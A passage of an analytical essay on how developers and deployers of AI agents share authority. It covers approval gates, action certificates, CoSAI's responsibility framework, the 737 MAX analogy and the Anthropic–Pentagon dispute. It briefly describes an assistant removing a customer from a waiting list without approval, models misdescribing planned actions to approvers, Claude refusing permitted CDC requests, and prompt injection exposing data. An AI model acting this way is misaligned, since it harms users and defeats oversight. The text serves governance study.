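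With this order, a permissive rule can never override a prohibition, and a kind of action nobody foresaw goes to a person. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a stricter design, which refuses any unknown kind of action and records the attempt so that staff can decide whether to define a rule for it. The design also checks its off switch at every request, so a disabled agent stops immediately instead of running until its login expires.

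The agent must not decide for itself when it needs approval. The Australian Signals Directorate leaves that decision to the people who design or operate the system. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default when the approver cannot be reached. An approval should also be narrow. In *ZeroGate* (2026), a pass covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. Changing the file or the destination requires a new pass. Under this scheme, a manager's approval to send the lawyers one letter could not be reused to send them the whole client file.

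Two companies in IMDA's guidance show how differently deployers limit what agents can do alone. Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of request to its IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Bank of Singapore is more cautious. Its agents read clients' financial documents and draft a memo on where the clients' wealth came from, but they cannot start work on their own or make any decision about a client.

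A deployer can keep control of the important decisions by setting limits on spending and scope instead of approving many actions separately. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a transfer cap equal to total base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees names, salaries or bank details, so an attacker who tricks it cannot extract them.

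If staff can undo an action, they can wait to check it until afterwards. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a control system that saves a checkpoint just before an action takes effect, so that it can roll back if a problem appears later. But rollback works only where somebody has built it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to news reports of an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and could not reverse the removal.

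A log lets people find out what happened and correct it, though it prevents nothing by itself. An agent should not be able to edit its own log, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding every request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. Software can also link each entry mathematically to the ones before it, so that people can detect changes to old entries. In the story of the purchasing agent, even a perfect log would show which agent approved the payments but not that an attacker was steering it.

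### Proof-Carrying Agent Actions

These controls are usually in different products, each with its own records. Publishing a file outside the company, for example, may appear as a typed command in one product, a tool call in another and a change of status in a third. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a common record called an action certificate, which belongs to the action and not to any supplier's product. The paper's title comes from proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s in which a program travels with a proof that a machine can check. An action certificate is weaker than such a proof because it lets others reconstruct and check how a decision came about but does not prove that the decision was right.

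Wang writes the certificate for an action *a* as C(a) = (E, Qr, Qh, P, I), where the letters stand for the following:

- **E, the action envelope**, describes the action in standard terms. It covers the agent, its goal, the systems and data it may use, and the people answerable for it, including whoever requested the action, whoever owns the policy and whoever has final authority.
- **Qr, the runtime receipts**, are records from the runtime, the software in which the agent operates. They can cover four stages: before the agent receives its input, before it uses a tool, after it uses the tool and before it delivers its output.
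- **Qh, the approval receipts**, record who approved or refused the action, and when.
- **P, the proof state**, holds what someone would need to replay the decision later.
- **I, the integrity references**, include digital fingerprints that reveal whether anyone has altered the record.

The envelope also contains ten facts about where the action's effects will go, which Wang calls its "externality context". They matter because you can't tell much about an action's danger from its name. "Share file" may mean sending a lunch menu to a colleague or a client's tax records to a stranger. Here they are for the bank whose agent wants to send a client's file to an outside law firm. The bank's answers and the other details of the example below are invented.

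| Fact on the certificate | The agent's first proposal |
|---|---|
| Type of destination | File-sharing service |
| Who can see it | Anyone with the link |
| Who owns the destination | An outside company |
| Whose area of that service it is | Not known to be the bank's or the law firm's |
| Whose account the agent uses | An employee's personal account |
| Which client software it uses | The bank's approved agent application |
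| Whether it writes outside the organisation | Yes |
| Whether the content is sensitive | Yes |
| Whether someone can reverse it | Staff can cancel the link but not recall a copy |
| Whether an approval could stop it | Yes, before the link exists |

The last fact is the most original part of the design. Many products can show that somebody clicked "approve", but the click may have come too late to matter. Wang distinguishes four classes of approval:

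- **Pre-execution gate:** the control system, or software attached to it, can hold the action before it has any effect.
- **Delegated runtime control:** other control software, closer to the agent, enforced the decision, and the certificate records this.
- **Runtime controlled:** the action ran under the agent platform's own control, without a firm stop for review.
- **Observe only:** the evidence arrived after the agent had acted or given up, so nobody can claim that a refusal would have stopped the action.

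Only the pre-execution gate clearly gives the bank's own approver the power to stop the file. Under delegated control, the bank relies on another system to enforce the rule. In the other two classes, pressing "refuse" may only record the supervisor's disapproval without stopping the file. A bank that knew which arrangement each of its agents used could keep agents with the weaker ones away from client files.

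### The client file at the five checkpoints

The certificate fills up as the action passes five checkpoints.

The first step is an admissibility check, in which the agent submits its proposed action before doing anything. The system can allow the action, allow it with a warning, block it, or require a simulation or approval first. Here the bank's rules block it because the agent proposed sharing a sensitive file through a public link from a personal account. The agent then proposes using the bank's own account and a link that only two named lawyers can open. The system now requires approval because the file is still sensitive and would still leave the bank.

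The system opens the action by creating the record that everything later will attach to. The record names the employee who made the request, the compliance officer who owns the policy, the department that runs the agent, and the manager with final authority over transfers in this dispute.

**3. Recording assumptions.** The agent states its assumptions. It took "the lawyers" to mean the firm named in the bank's engagement letter, and assumed that the letter was still in force and that the firm needed the complete file. Wang includes this step because a later reader would otherwise learn what happened but not what the system had assumed.

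**4. Approval.** The software holds the link while the manager reviews the recipients, the file and the assumptions. The manager notices that the file includes papers about a different loan and refuses to send the whole file. The agent prepares a smaller set of documents. Because the content has changed, the bank treats this as a new action and checks it again, and the manager then approves it.

**5. Closing the outcome.** The system records that the link went live, who could open it and when it expired. The refused transfer also gets a finished certificate, which Wang calls a non-execution proof. This could help the bank if the client later complained that the bank had shared the whole file.

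Months later, an auditor can replay the decision. The software recalculates the risk result, then checks the result, the policy and the record's fingerprint against the certificate. It reports any differences or missing evidence. If the bank has since changed its policy, the auditor will see that the decision followed the old one.

The procedure would have caught the public link and the unrelated papers, but it might not have caught a wrong fact. If the bank had dismissed the law firm the week before and nobody had updated the list of approved firms, the certificate would have contained the same error.

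*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) addresses this problem by requiring independent sources to confirm each fact. The agent cannot carry out important actions itself. It declares the action it proposes and receives a random number that identifies the request. It then collects signed statements from the systems that hold the relevant facts. Each statement is tied to that number and has an expiry time. A central hub checks that every required statement is genuine, current and about this request, and then applies a fixed rule. For the bank, the contracts department's register might confirm the law firm, and the records system might confirm that the documents belong to this dispute. The agent cannot forge either statement because it does not have the signing keys.

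Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the method has limits. A signature shows that a source made a statement, not that the statement is true. A fact can change between the check and the action, though a short expiry time reduces the risk. An agent could also reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that each pass the check, a problem Kaptein and colleagues raise about permissions. Collecting the statements also takes time, so the method suits sensitive material such as a client file better than something minor such as a lunch menu.

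### What the evaluation found

Wang tested the certificate system on 24 templates of agent actions. Running each template in four kinds of runtime produced 96 traces, or recorded runs. The runtimes were a programmer's toolkit for building agents, a gateway that passes requests to a model, a hosted agent platform, and a system that only imports records afterwards. Each trace had one correct decision under the benchmark: allow (24 traces), simulate first (20), require approval (28) or block (24).

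The certificate system made the correct decision in all 96 cases. A set of static rules was correct in 56 cases (58.3%), and a heuristic that reduced each action to a single risk score was correct in 36 (37.5%).

The static rules caught every severe case, just as the certificate system did, so the gap between them is less impressive than it looks. The test does not show that certificates catch dangerous actions that simple rules miss, although the risk-score heuristic did miss some, catching 77.8% of the severe cases. The static rules were too cautious, and only 40% of the actions they blocked deserved it. Needless blocks are a real problem in a bank, and staff who meet them every day will look for ways round the system.

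The system sent 29.2% of traces to human review, as would any system with a perfect score, because the benchmark labelled 28 of its 96 traces as needing approval. Wang presents the figure as evidence about the burden on reviewers, but it repeats the accuracy result, and a real bank's share would depend on its own mix of actions. The computing overhead does seem negligible, with an average delay of 0.35 milliseconds.

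The ablations, in which Wang removed one component at a time, are more informative:

- **Without the facts about where effects go**, accuracy fell to 0.875 and the share sent to review fell to 16.7%. The system stopped asking for approval of some actions that are risky mainly because they cross a boundary.
- **Without the classes of approval**, accuracy fell to 0.917 and the share sent to review rose to 37.5%.
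- **Without the integrity references**, the decisions did not change, but the system could no longer produce a stable fingerprint for any record, and the share of traces with a complete proof fell from 1.000 to 0.708.

Each component therefore does a different job, as the design intends. But the losses are small in absolute terms. A fall to 0.875 means 12 wrong traces, and since every template appears four times, as few as three templates could account for all of them.

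A larger difficulty is that outsiders cannot check the results. Wang published the totals but withheld the scenarios, the thresholds, the weights in the risk-score heuristic and some of the decision rules, to avoid revealing how the system works. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the two weaker methods were reasonable competitors or whether a bank's compliance officer would agree with the "correct" decisions. Wang also built the system being tested, OSuite. It is a product of Wang's company, Ond Holdings, and Product Hunt's *OSuite* advertises it as a "governance control plane for AI agent fleets". A perfect score under these conditions mostly shows that the software does what Wang designed it to do. Wang concedes that the result does not mean the problem is solved or that performance would hold up as conditions change.

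The benchmark also does not measure how well people would use their authority to approve or reject actions. A trace counts as correct if the system sends it for approval, regardless of what the approver would have done next.

The most useful figure may be the weakest result, receipt completeness, which is the share of expected runtime stages for which a record arrived. It averaged 0.516. Wang attributes this to the deliberate mix of runtimes, some of which report little or only after the event. Many companies have a similar mix. If an agent runs in an import-only system, the certificate can record that the bank had final authority over the transfer, but the bank will learn of the transfer only after the file has been sent.

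## The case for dividing authority, and how the two layers work together

The case for control at release is about extreme harms, and the case for control by the deployer is about everyday actions, so someone can accept both. Wang accepts both and turns them into a rule for who decides each kind of question.

| Question | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should a dangerous capability be released, scaled up or given access to dangerous tools? | The developer, or an authority above it | It sees the evidence of catastrophic risk earliest |
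| Should this action go ahead under this organisation's policies and approvals? | The deployer | It bears the consequences and knows the deciding facts |
| Should an action go ahead when it raises both kinds of risk? | Both | Each control settles a different matter |

The bank alone decides whether to send the client's file in the loan dispute. Other cases require decisions from both the developer and the deployer. Suppose a hospital's security team wants an agent to attack the hospital's own network to find its weak points. The developer must decide whether this customer may use the model for offensive security work at all. The hospital must decide which machines the agent may access, and whether the test can run tonight if a patient monitor depends on one of them.

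*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning the use of agents, helps explain why one answer cannot replace the other. It requires evidence that the technology works; permission under law, contract and company policy; and a decision by someone accountable to accept the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others, so an agent that tests well may still lack permission to act, and one that a manager has approved may still be unreliable.

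The rule is less clear for tool access. Wang gives the developer the decision about "dangerous tool access", but system builders and deployers connect tools to a model. On a broad reading, the developer could decide whether the hospital may link its agent to a network scanner, and would then have a continuing say in how every customer sets up its systems. On a narrower reading, which fits the rest of Wang's argument better, the developer decides which customers may have a dangerous ability, and the customer decides what to connect.

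### Five objections

Wang considers five objections to giving deployers the final say over actions. The most serious is that a bank or hospital might overrule safety limits whose purpose it doesn't understand. Wang concedes that deployers should not be able to do this. A developer may deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic deployment, but that does not entitle it to judge ordinary approvals. The reply works because it concedes so much, but Wang overlooks how access can accumulate. An agent that gains a little more access with each approval could end up with powers that nobody would have granted all at once, even though no single approval looked like a release decision.

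Wang answers the objection that deployers vary in competence by proposing that developers set a minimum standard, but doesn't say how high that standard may go. A developer that insisted on approving every outgoing file would leave the bank nothing to decide. It would be safer to limit the standard to requirements that don't depend on local facts, such as a working off switch.

The objection from opacity is that developers may know about faults their customers can't see. Wang replies that developers should disclose more, and that the bank must still decide who may receive its files. This is the least convincing of the five replies, because an approver often learns about an action from the agent itself. If a model sometimes misdescribes what it is about to do, even a manager who knows the law firm well may approve a link for two named lawyers while the agent creates a public one. The reply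 holds only if developers disclose such faults, which they have commercial reasons not to do, or if the bank's software checks the link without relying on the agent's description.

Some customers would prefer to leave everything to the developer because it is cheaper and easier. They would still have a duty to explain incidents, as Wang says, but that doesn't show they are making a mistake. A dental practice that accepts its supplier's default settings has arguably used its authority by choosing them. The arrangement becomes a problem if the practice can't see the settings or reverse its decision.

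The last objection concerns firms that buy everything from one supplier. Wang concedes more to it than necessary, because such a firm still knows which lawyers it has hired and answers to its clients. The greater worry is that the developer builds the check on its own product, so one mistake could disable both controls.

### When the developer and the deployer disagree

Wang's rule requires both controls in mixed cases but includes no way to resolve a conflict between them. If the developer permits something and the hospital refuses, it doesn't happen, because nobody can force the hospital to run an agent. If the hospital wants to go ahead and the developer refuses, the outcome depends on who runs the model. A developer that hosts the model can block the request, but a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers can go ahead anyway.

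With hosted models, then, either side can block an action, and nothing happens when they disagree. Inaction is usually safe when the worry is a biological weapon, but it may be dangerous during a cyberattack. Suppose the hospital finds intruders on its network and asks its agent to analyze their software. The developer's filter flags the request as involving malicious code and blocks it. The developer doesn't know that the hospital is the victim, and the intruders keep locking patient records while the hospital contests the block.

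Someone also has to decide which cases count as mixed. Whoever can label an action a catastrophic risk can veto it, so a developer that defines danger broadly could claim a say in many of the bank's decisions. Developers' filters already sort some cases this way, usually without the customer's involvement.

The best tie-break is probably to give the developer a veto over a short, published list of harms and let it only warn about anything else. Customers who regularly need a restricted ability could get clearance in advance, as Anthropic's approved organisations do for Mythos. Anyone else should be able to appeal to someone outside the developer, perhaps the public agency that tests models. But an appeal that took a week would be useless to the hospital, so advance clearance would have to cover most cases.

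### What each side needs to know from the other

The hospital and the developer disagree about the filter mostly because the developer didn't know who was asking and why. If the developer had known, it might have agreed with the hospital. Dividing authority therefore means that developers and deployers need to share information with each other.

| Information | Direction | What the bank or developer could do with it |
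|---|---|---|
| Test results, including failures | Developer to deployer | The bank decides which actions need a person's approval |
| Known limits | Developer to deployer | The bank keeps the agent off tasks that it handles badly |
| Change notices | Developer to deployer | The bank repeats its own tests before relying on the new version |
| Incidents and near misses | Deployer to developer | The developer finds a fault that affects other customers |
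| Signs of misuse | Deployer to developer | The developer updates its filters or suspends an account |
| Wrongful refusals | Deployer to developer | The developer stops blocking legitimate work |

Change notices are the easiest of these to neglect. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, point out that updates often spread automatically, without review. They are concerned with attackers hiding something harmful in an update, but an update nobody has tampered with can also cause problems. A bank may have let its agent send routine letters unsupervised because the old version rarely confused two clients. If the new version confuses clients more often, the bank's permission rests on evidence about a model it no longer uses.

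Batzolis and colleagues also describe responsibility changing hands three times. It passes from those who prepare the data to those who train the model, then to those who distribute it, and finally to the deployer, who takes on primary accountability, typically without being able to see the earlier decisions. They sorted 33 provisions from EU law, a US framework and an international standard by the stage they apply to. Of the 11 that concern data and model development, 10 shape decisions, while all 22 that apply later require evidence such as documents, logs and reports. The sorting involved judgement, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that a deployer can have complete paperwork and still know little about the choices that made its system safe or unsafe.

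System builders have the same difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues note that system builders depend on the developer's assurances about how a model behaves and on access to information about its limits. If a system builder receives a warning and does not pass it on, the bank is no better off than if the developer had not issued it.

Even if a warning reaches the bank, it may be in a document that the approver never reads. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes making developers build the information into the agent. Before any act that is irreversible, affects outsiders, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the agent would have to describe its plan and get a clear yes. When it made a recommendation, it would also have to show its sources, its confidence and whether its training covered this sort of case. The developer would be responsible for the quality of the question, and the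 user would still decide the answer. But the proposal relies on the agent's own descriptions, so it would not catch a model that confidently misdescribes its plan.

Deployers face different obstacles in sharing information with developers. A bank can't send a developer its clients' files to illustrate a fault, and it may not want the developer to know how often its staff make mistakes. But it could usually report the model version, the kind of action, what the agent got wrong and whether the approval gate caught it, without naming a client. Developers also can't publish every known trick for getting past their safeguards, because attackers would read the list too.

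### The Coalition for Secure AI's allocation

The most detailed attempt to assign these duties is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards organisation OASIS Open. It divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model. Each layer contains components, and each component should have exactly one accountable party.

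The framework's worked example is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The attack gets past a customer service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database.

| Party | What it is accountable for |
|---|---|
| Developer | The base model's weakness to such attacks, and documenting that weakness |
| Platform provider, which hosts the system | Separating customers' systems so that the damage can't spread |
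| System builder | Safeguards, checks on inputs, and limits on the data the chatbot can reach |
| Deployer | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may use, and responding to the incident |

This improves on asking whose fault the leak was, because each party gets a question it can answer. It also includes the system builder, whom Wang's rule leaves out.

The allocation of accountability changes as agents become more independent. CoSAI uses six levels, from L0, where the system only supplies information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several areas and people review them afterwards. At the lowest two levels, the user or deployer is accountable for everything the agent does. At L2 and L3, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the system builder, which must make the approval steps and limits work. At L4 and L5, the company that supplies the agent platform shares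 that accountability. The deployer remains accountable throughout for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when people should step in.

This moves accountability away from the deployer just as the agent takes more decisions in the deployer's name, which seems to be the reverse of Wang's position. The two are compatible if accountability for behaviour means answering for whether the limits work, while the deployer answers for where it set them. If a bank capped payments at £500, it would answer for choosing that limit, and the system builder would answer if the agent paid £5,000. But the shared accountability at L4 and L5 is hard to reconcile with the principle of one accountable party, and those are the levels where it would be most useful to know who is accountable.

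CoSAI also lists the evidence that each supplier should give its customers. A developer should provide at least a description of the model and its limits, documentation of its training data, tests for bias, the results of simulated attacks, and a list of software components. A supplier of agent platforms should document how its agents behave and how to override them. Someone must test the override every quarter for agents at L2 and L3, and test the off switch every month or after each new deployment for the most independent agents.

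A sample table of interventions ranges from an automatic nudge, through a pause for review, to an emergency shutdown ordered by an executive. None of its steps includes contacting the developer. That is reasonable when a chatbot breaks company policy, but if a deployer shuts down an agent for trying to escape its controls, it has information that all the developer's other customers need.

The framework leaves penalties to law and contracts. A developer could therefore accept its row in the table, fail to document a known weakness, and face no penalty unless the customer had negotiated one.

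### How much protection a second check adds

People often justify two layers by saying that one will catch what the other misses. How much the second layer helps depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that control at release misses 10% of harmful cases and the deployer's review misses 20%. If the failures are independent, 2% of harmful cases (0.10 × 0.20) get past both layers.

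Failures are rarely independent, because a case that is hard for one check is often hard for the other. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, then:

P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With a correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12, or 5.6%. The deployer's review still misses 20% of harmful cases overall, but it misses 56% of the cases that matter, which are those the developer also missed.

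People may also relax when they think someone else has already checked. If the bank's reviewers trust the developer's safeguards and start to miss half of the harmful cases, the two layers together still miss 5%, even if their failures are independent.

| Assumption | Harmful cases that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 5.6% |
| Reviewers relax and miss half | 5% |
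| Reviewers relax, and correlation of 0.3 | 9.5% |
| Control at release alone | 10% |

In the 9.5% case the bank is paying for a review that does almost nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a starker example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, and in 10% of cases if they were perfectly correlated. The paper is about methods of making AI systems safe, and it tentatively concludes that many of them share weaknesses, but the same arithmetic applies to dividing authority between developer and deployer.

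A bank could easily create such a correlation by using the developer's model to check the proposed actions of an agent built on it. Buying the checker from another developer may help less than expected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models, which found that errors became more correlated as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. A rule that files may go only to firms on an approved list is cruder than either model, but it isn't prone to the same errors.

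Adding a check also stops more legitimate work. If control at release wrongly stops 5% of proper requests, the deployer's review wrongly stops 10%, and the two fail independently, together they stop 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, adding the deployer's review cuts the number of harmful requests that succeed from 10 to 2, and raises the number of proper requests stopped from about 5,000 to about 14,500. The added review would be justified if it prevented eight attacks on hospitals, but not if it prevented eight minor errors, such as letters with the wrong letterhead.

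The calculation treats control at release as a filter that examines each case, which is only roughly true. A developer's screening of individual requests works that way, but a release decision applies to a whole model. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of getting through, then nine times out of ten the deployers have no harmful cases of this kind to catch. The tenth time, they face every harmful case without help and miss 20% of them. On average, 2% of harmful cases still get through, but the harm happens all at once and to every customer.

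Multiplying the miss rates is also valid only for harms that both sides check for. Release tests can't detect that a bank has picked the wrong law firm, so the combined miss rate for that mistake is the bank's 20%. A criminal group won't review its own attack, so the combined miss rate for that attack is the developer's 10%. For most harms, then, dividing authority gives each side a job that the other can't do and provides no backup. The two checks back each other up only in mixed cases, such as the hospital's security test.

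### Aircraft, pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has divided authority in a similar way for decades. The US regulator certifies aircraft, a process Amodei wants to copy, but leaves the pilot to decide whether to land in a storm. Under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes the airline responsible for operational control and puts the pilot in command of the aircraft and crew during the flight.

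The pilot's rule also covers emergencies, which Wang's rule doesn't. A pilot who must act immediately may depart from the operating rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the regulator a written report if asked. A hospital could similarly let staff skip one of its own approval gates in a crisis and explain themselves later. By the same analogy, the hospital couldn't unlock an ability that the developer had withheld, because the pilot's exception applies to the rules for flying and not to the certification of the aircraft.

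Comparing AI deployers to pilots is too generous to deployers in some ways. Pilots hold licences, train for emergencies and sit in the aircraft they command, whereas a manager who approves an agent's payments may have had an hour's training and is in no physical danger if a payment goes wrong.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this division can fail. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. The software read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and in both crashes a faulty reading set it off repeatedly. The main source here is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

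Boeing withheld each kind of information that a developer would owe a deployer:

- **A change.** In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. A few hours later it asked the regulator for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the regulator eventually agreed.
- **A test result.** One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Six internal documents repeated the warning between 2015 and 2018, and Boeing could find no record of having shared any of them with the regulator.
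- **A known limit.** An alert that should have told crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing knew this and kept delivering the aircraft.

Information also failed to pass from one crew to the next. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same plane's nose kept dropping on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the control MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had solved the problem. Information given to an airline could also fail to reach its pilots. Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a presentation in 2014 with two slides on MCAS, but the airline's pilots never received the information.

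The US rule did not govern these Indonesian and Ethiopian flights, but on paper their captains also had the final say. They could not use that authority well against a system they had not been properly told about. Even knowing about it might not have been enough. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that if a pilot failed to counter just two activations, the control column became too heavy to move. An approval gate can fail in the same way if the approver has the right to refuse but no time to do so.

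The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the missing information had weakened certification too. Boeing had presented MCAS to the regulator as a modification of an existing system, so the regulator did not examine it closely. After the first crash, the regulator's draft review still found no breach of the rules. The certifier and the pilot were supposed to be separate protections, but both relied on what Boeing told them, so they failed together. The equivalent for the bank would be a developer that knew its model sometimes misreported where it was sending a file, but told neither the outside testers nor the manager who has to approve the link.

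## Whether a developer may limit what a lawful customer does

AI developers often keep some say over how customers use a model, even customers who break no law. Boeing, by contrast, had no say in where a pilot flew an aircraft after delivery. Limits on use are hard to fit into Wang's rule that developers decide on release and deployers decide on each action, because a developer writes the limit before any particular action comes up, but the limit matters only when somebody tries to act.

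### How developers influence actions after release

The most visible limit is the contract's usage policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's customers agree not to use Claude for "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A usage policy resembles a release decision because it covers whole categories of use. But somebody has to decide whether a given investigation counts as mass surveillance or ordinary intelligence work, and if the developer decides, it is judging an individual action.

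Developers also train models to refuse some requests. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has blocked Claude from certain tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. A customer can plan around a list of banned tasks but will find it much harder to predict how a model will apply a principle.

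When a trained model refuses a request, nobody at the developer has reviewed it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency had every right to make these requests, and no one at Anthropic had decided to obstruct public health officials. The refusals resulted from training the model for all users. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

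A developer can also change what customers can do when it releases a new model. A customer may have spent months learning which tasks its agent handles well, and the new model may refuse some of them. The customer can keep the old model for a while, but it then goes without the new one's improvements.

A developer that hosts a model can close a customer's account. This stops all the customer's uses of the model, proper or improper, so it is a crude way to object to one of them. The threat of closure may matter more than closure itself. A bank that runs hundreds of agents on one model will probably avoid a doubtful use that could get its account closed, even if its own lawyers think the use is fine.

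A developer loses some of these powers when the customer runs the model on separate systems. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes software that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. Once a model is on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It therefore could not have enforced its usage policy there by technical means or seen a breach. The policy relied on the customer's promise to follow it, and the most heated argument so far about a developer's limits was over whether the customer had to make that promise.

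### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It kept two prohibitions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI system itself identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike.

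For about two years these limits caused little trouble. The military gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, they discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

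Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake might do. It made a similar point about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A developer that has tested its model is well placed to judge the model's reliability. It may also be right about whether the law protects citizens well enough, but it has no special expertise on that question.

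Amodei told the department that the proposals came from knowledge of how the models fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. This offer would have made the limit more flexible, since the alternative was no exceptions, but it would also have had a company's executives approving or refusing a military action while it was under way. If Michael's recollection is accurate, this was the closest Anthropic came in the negotiations to claiming authority over individual actions.

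The department grew more suspicious in early 2026, after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's account of the appeal, links the executive's questions to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's competence. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic did not object to the use, but Michael still wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

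Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

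Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, accusing the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced the designation and told everyone who did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determinations, under two statutes, are dated 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

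### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to be brought there. The other went to the federal district court in northern California, where Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August.

The statute before Judge Lin, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from a law that Congress passed because it was worried about tampering with military technology. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin held that Congress had aimed this definition at covert acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly for two years, and insisting on a contract term does not make a supplier an adversary.

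The government's technical case had also shrunk. Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this, which the government did not rebut. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Judge Lin replied that the department and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before use, and that the department chooses when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only thing that set Anthropic apart was the government's lack of trust in it.

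Judge Lin concluded that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism, and that the measures were therefore unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. The judge also found that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to order military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost on one claim, that the President had violated the separation of powers.

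The ruling did not give Anthropic a right to keep the department as a customer. Judge Lin repeatedly said the department could choose another AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

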